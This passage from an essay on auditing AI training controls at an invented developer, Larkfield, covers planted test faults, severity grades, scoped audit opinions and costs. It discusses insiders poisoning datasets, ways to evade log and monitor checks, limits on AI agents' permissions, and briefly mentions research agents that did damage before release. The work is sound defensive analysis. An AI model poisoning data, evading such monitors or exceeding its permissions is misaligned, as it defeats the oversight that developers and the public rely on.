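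Each test fault should look like an attack but do no harm if the controls miss it. For example, one fault might make a data filter skip a folder that the auditor has already confirmed is empty. Another might add 250 documents containing a meaningless phrase to a dataset that no training run is due to use. A second specialist should check that each fault is harmless.

Reviewers may know that Larkfield runs such tests, but not when. The auditor should spread the faults over several months, because a reviewer who catches one may warn colleagues. Some reviewers will read more carefully because a test is possible, which is a benefit in itself.

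If a reviewer approves a fault, the engineer who agreed to submit it withdraws it before the merge. As a second barrier, the job scheduler should block training from any version that contains a listed fault. The auditor then checks the lineage records to confirm that no audited run loaded one. If a run did, Larkfield should hold back that run's checkpoints until a specialist confirms that the fault had no effect.

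Suppose the reviewers catch all 20 faults. By the same formula as before, their true miss rate could still be as high as 14% at 95% confidence (1 − 0.05^(1/20)). At that rate, an insider who submitted five harmful changes would have a 53% chance of getting at least one through. If the reviewers caught all of 60 faults, the upper limit would fall to 4.9%. But if the 20 faults included only five changes to datasets, the miss rate for dataset changes could be as high as 45%.

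These limits apply only to attacks that resemble the planted faults. A tester may spend a day designing a fault, but an insider can study colleagues for months and learn who approves changes quickly and when. A perfect score is therefore decent evidence that reviewers would catch mistakes and clumsy attacks, but weaker evidence that they would catch a skilled insider. A bad score is more conclusive, because reviewers who miss eight of 20 faults designed by a stranger would probably do no better against a colleague who knows their habits.

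### Three grades of weakness

Financial auditors sort flaws in controls into three grades, which need only modest changes for AI training.

| Grade | PCAOB meaning, in brief | Adapted meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Deficiency | A control's design or operation doesn't let staff prevent or detect misstatements in time | The same, for mistakes and unauthorised changes in the training pipeline |
| Significant deficiency | Less severe than a material weakness, but important enough for those who oversee financial reporting | Less severe than a material weakness, but important enough for the board committee |
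| Material weakness | A reasonable possibility that the controls will not prevent or detect a material misstatement in time | A reasonable possibility that a significant mistake or unauthorised change will affect an audited model's weights or release, and that nobody will catch it in time |

A training audit should define "in time" as before anyone inside or outside the company uses the model for work. Models can do damage before release, as OpenAI's research agents did in July 2026.

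The PCAOB bases severity on how likely the controls are to fail and how large the resulting misstatement could be, but doesn't require the auditor to calculate a probability. Size is a poor guide to harm in training, so it is more useful to consider how many people could exploit the flaw and whether a later check would catch them.

A later check can lower a finding's grade only if it is precise enough. Reading 100 random conversations from a post-training dataset works well if 3% are poisoned. If only 0.1% are, the reviewer has only about a 10% chance of seeing one, so the check would do little to offset a missing approval.

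Here are four invented findings at Larkfield, graded this way.

| Finding | Against mistakes | Against insiders | Grade |
|---|---|---|---|
| A leaver's account stayed live for 40 days. Nobody used it, and it could only propose changes | Little effect | A former employee could propose a change, but a reviewer would still have to approve it | Deficiency |
| Data engineers can run scripts that alter post-training data without a second approval | A faulty script can damage a dataset unnoticed | One person can add poisoned examples | Material weakness |
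| Three administrators can edit the logs, but an outside auditor receives the latest hash every hour | Little effect | An administrator could destroy evidence, but the auditor would usually see that something had changed | Significant deficiency |
| The chief executive told a team to merge a reward-code change without review, and nobody recorded the exception | Nobody checked the change for mistakes | An executive can bypass review by asking | Material weakness |

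The facts behind a finding matter more than its label. The leaver's account would be a material weakness if someone could use it to replace a checkpoint. Nine such accounts among 60 leavers would be at least a significant deficiency, because they would show that Larkfield doesn't close accounts reliably.

Without the hourly hash, the administrators' access to the logs would also be a material weakness, and the auditor could not trust the logs as evidence for other tests. Under the PCAOB rules, if a company restricts an auditor's work, the auditor must decline to give an opinion or withdraw. An auditor who has only logs that someone could have rewritten undetected is in much the same position.

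The severity of a finding doesn't depend on whether harm occurred. Larkfield's managers will probably still dispute the grade for the executive's exception, since it was a single change, made to meet a deadline, and it did no harm. The PCAOB treats any fraud by senior management, however small, as an indicator of a material weakness. A rushed exception isn't necessarily fraud, but this one showed that staff would skip review when told to and that the repository's settings didn't prevent it.

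Deficiencies can be more serious in combination. If a dismissed engineer's account still works and can run unreviewed data scripts, the engineer could poison a dataset remotely. The auditor therefore has to consider which findings one person could exploit together before grading them separately.

### Five opinions instead of one

In a financial audit, a single material weakness requires an adverse opinion on the company's controls as a whole. If auditors applied this rule to an AI developer, a customer worried about carelessness and a government worried about spies would get the same opinion. A separate opinion on each of the five cases in the audit plan, from an honest mistake to an AI agent, is more informative.

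Suppose Larkfield fixes the four findings, closes its emergency route and makes its next model, Model 8, entirely under the new rules. The auditor's opinions might then read as follows.

> From 1 February to 30 November 2027, Larkfield maintained effective controls against honest mistakes in the code, data, settings and checkpoints used to make Model 8. This opinion does not cover harmful text that outsiders published on the web or whether the approved design was safe. It lapses if Larkfield trains Model 8 further.

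> From 1 February to 30 November 2027, Larkfield's controls gave reasonable assurance that no employee acting alone could make an unapproved change to Model 8's code, data, settings or checkpoints. This opinion does not cover executives or any harmful change that a reviewer approved without recognising the harm. It lapses if Larkfield trains Model 8 further or if evidence emerges that someone altered the logs.

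> From 1 February to 30 November 2027, Larkfield did not maintain effective controls against two colluding employees. An author and a reviewer could have put a harmful change into Model 8's code or data. The auditor did not test controls against larger groups. This adverse opinion on Model 8 does not lapse.

> The auditor gives no opinion on whether an executive with authority over the controls altered Model 8 between 1 February and 30 November 2027. The auditor examined the approval rules and every recorded exception, but relied on staff and records that executives could influence. This statement gives no assurance, so it has no expiry date.

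> From 1 February to 30 November 2027, Larkfield's controls gave reasonable assurance that AI agents could not merge changes, start official runs, alter evaluations or delete logs for Model 8. This opinion does not cover harmful proposals from agents that a person approved. It lapses if Larkfield trains Model 8 further or if evidence emerges that an agent exceeded its permissions.

The opinion on collusion is adverse even if the repository picks one of 100 reviewers at random. An author who submits 100 changes a year has a 63% chance of being assigned a particular accomplice at least once (1 − 0.99^100). The author can wait until this happens on a harmless change, then add the harmful edit and have the accomplice approve it. Larkfield could close most of this gap by requiring another randomly chosen reviewer whenever an author edits a change after a reviewer has been assigned.

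The PCAOB requires management to confirm in writing its disclosures to the auditor, and treats a refusal as a restriction on the audit. The auditor could still ask Larkfield's executives to sign a similar statement listing every exception they granted. A dishonest executive might sign an incomplete list, but that would be a specific false statement that a colleague could expose.

The auditor should not add that the audit found no lesser deficiencies. The PCAOB forbids this statement in reports on financial controls because the auditor doesn't search for every such deficiency, and readers could take it to mean that none exist.

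### When an opinion should expire

Unlike an opinion on a company's current controls, an opinion on how the company made a particular model doesn't become outdated when the controls change. If Larkfield's controls worked while it made Model 8, that remains true of those exact weights. The opinion should therefore identify the released checkpoint by its hash and lapse when Larkfield trains the model further or new evidence undermines the audit.

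An opinion on current controls can quickly become outdated. Brundage and colleagues warn that changes to an AI system can make an audit's conclusion misleading within days or weeks. Gomez and colleagues judge that assurance fades fastest for tests of models, more slowly for systems such as access control and logging, and slowest for governance. Larkfield might treat an opinion on its access controls as valid for six months and one on its board committee as valid for a year, with both expiring earlier if it changes its approval rules.

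### A date, a period or a continuous check

Suppose a Larkfield administrator switches off the approval rule for one day in June, merges a change and switches it back on. The three common kinds of audit would treat this very differently.

| Kind of audit | What it would show | What could defeat it |
|---|---|---|
| Report as of 31 December | The rule was on that day | The administrator need only restore the rule before the test |
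| Report covering the year | The setting's history has a one-day gap in June | The administrator deletes the history before the auditor reads it |
| Continuous check | The auditor receives an alert within the hour | The administrator disables the check, or sends it false readings |

Surprise visits would help only a little. Twelve visits on random days would have about a 3% chance of catching the rule switched off.

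The report covering the period is the minimum for a trained model. Continuous checks make it stronger because they leave an insider less time to remove traces of tampering. Software can compare settings, hashes and approvals this way, but it can't detect whether a reviewer understood a change or an executive put pressure on someone. Alerts should go straight to the auditor, because the administrator may be able to suppress internal ones.

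The PCAOB doesn't require auditors to repeat the full test of a fully automated control every year if they can verify that it hasn't changed since they tested it and they continue to find the general controls around it effective. At Larkfield, a nightly comparison of hashes could confirm that the program that blocks unapproved training jobs is still the version the auditor tested.

A report as of a single date can confirm a repair. The PCAOB's *AS 6115* lets an auditor give an opinion on whether one named material weakness still exists on a date that management chooses. Once Larkfield requires a second approval for data scripts, it could ask for such an opinion without waiting for the annual audit. The auditor would test the repair by trying to run an unapproved script. The opinion would not cover any model trained before the repair.

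### Do certificates breed false confidence?

One objection to publishing such opinions is that many people will see that a developer passed an audit and read no further. Desai warns that customers could mistake a favourable but narrow report for a broader endorsement. Marketing for certificates can encourage this mistake. *AICPA, AIUC Team on AI Assurance Certification* (Bramwell, 2026) reports that the two organisations call their joint product the first comprehensive, independent review of business risk from AI systems and agents. A customer could easily assume that "comprehensive" includes how the developer trained the underlying model.

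SOC 2 reports have a similar problem, and accountants themselves are worried about their quality. The Journal of Accountancy's *Promises of fast and easy threaten SOC credibility* warns that large numbers of low-quality reports could erode confidence in the service. It also cautions auditors who get clients through referral platforms that unrealistic deadlines, or a platform's promises of favourable outcomes, could call their independence into question. *AICPA guides peer reviewers to address SOC 2 risks*, in the same journal, raises concerns about firms that take on high volumes of SOC 2 work. Peer review is a fairly slow safeguard, because enrolled firms need one only every three years (AICPA, *Peer Review Summary*, 2025) and could issue hundreds of poor reports in between.

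In March 2026 an anonymous writer accused Delve, a start-up that helps companies obtain SOC 2 reports, of faking its customers' compliance (Deepdelver, 2026, *Delve*). According to Mondaq's *The Delve Scandal*, the allegations include fraudulent audit reports and fabricated evidence for hundreds of customers. Inc.'s *The Delve Scandal* cites a claim that the leaked reports all used identical language to describe how well one security procedure worked.

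Delve denied much of this. It said overlap was to be expected when companies adopt standard sets of controls, and that its templates were "starting points only". Identical wording is weak evidence of fraud, since companies with the same control may describe it the same way. Identical test results would be more suspicious, and Mondaq suggests that a finding of zero incidents across dozens of organisations should make readers curious. The allegations are still disputed, but the case shows how little a customer can learn about an audit from the report alone.

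The confirmed failures in other fields are stronger evidence for the objection. DigiNotar and Symantec's certificate authorities had passed audits, and most of the companies in Rice and Weber's study had reported that their controls were effective while publishing false accounts.

Without an audit, the public has only the company's word. Larkfield could announce that it requires two-party review, and nobody outside would know that 500 people could skip it. An auditor who tried to merge a change alone would discover the gap in minutes. Inspectors who checked the locks at the National Security Agency also found that its two-person rule was weaker than the announcement had suggested. A narrow opinion is useful if someone independent has tested a specific claim and readers can see what the testing covered.

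This reply is convincing for mistakes and lone employees, where the auditor can test the controls directly. It fails for executives because they control the records the auditor relies on, so the audit adds little to the company's own assurance. The draft opinion on executives therefore states this limitation openly. Larkfield should have to publish all five opinions together, and its contract with the auditor should forbid it from advertising only the favourable ones.

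Changes to the SOC 2 criteria could also help. The AICPA is accepting comments on proposed updates until mid-January, according to the Journal of Accountancy. If the criteria required a company's description of its system to state whether training is included, customers would be told when it is left out, which is the most important gap.

### What the testing might cost

Little public evidence exists on what a control audit of AI training costs. Gomez and colleagues give only broad ratings, with governance audits low in cost, audits of system controls medium and tests of models high. The nearest comparisons are the median rise of $219,000 in audit fees that the GAO found for companies that lost their exemption, and the roughly $400,000 of computing that METR used at OpenAI, not counting anyone's time.

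For Larkfield, a rough estimate in hours shows where the money would go. The figures are assumptions, including the price of $300 an hour.

| Work | Hours | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Write and check the script that matches changes to approvals | 80 | $24,000 |
| Follow up 50 exceptions, at two hours each | 100 | $30,000 |
| Repeat the review of 60 random changes, at half an hour each | 30 | $9,000 |
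| Repeat the review of 2,000 sensitive changes, at half an hour each | 1,000 | $300,000 |
| Design, plant and remove 60 faults, at eight hours each | 480 | $144,000 |
| Test access, logs and agents' permissions | 200 | $60,000 |
| Interview executives and write the opinions | 160 | $48,000 |
| Total | 2,050 | $615,000 |

Larkfield would learn a good deal about carelessness from the first three items, which cost $63,000. Most of the other $552,000 pays for tests aimed at insiders. So a developer that shops for the cheapest audit will probably get one that tests mainly for mistakes, and a customer who sees only the word "audited" can't tell which kind of audit it was.

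Desai points out that an expensive process could shut out smaller developers. A small developer would have fewer changes to review again, but planting 60 faults costs about the same for a team of 20 people as for a company of 2,000. The small developer might plant only 20 faults and accept the weaker conclusion, as long as the opinion states how many were planted.

An auditor needs less evidence to conclude that a control doesn't work than to conclude that it does, so bad controls usually cost less to audit. If Larkfield had never closed its emergency route, the auditor could have asked an engineer to use it on the first morning to merge a harmless repair alone. Once the merge succeeded, the auditor could have reported a material weakness and saved most of the money set aside for testing reviews.
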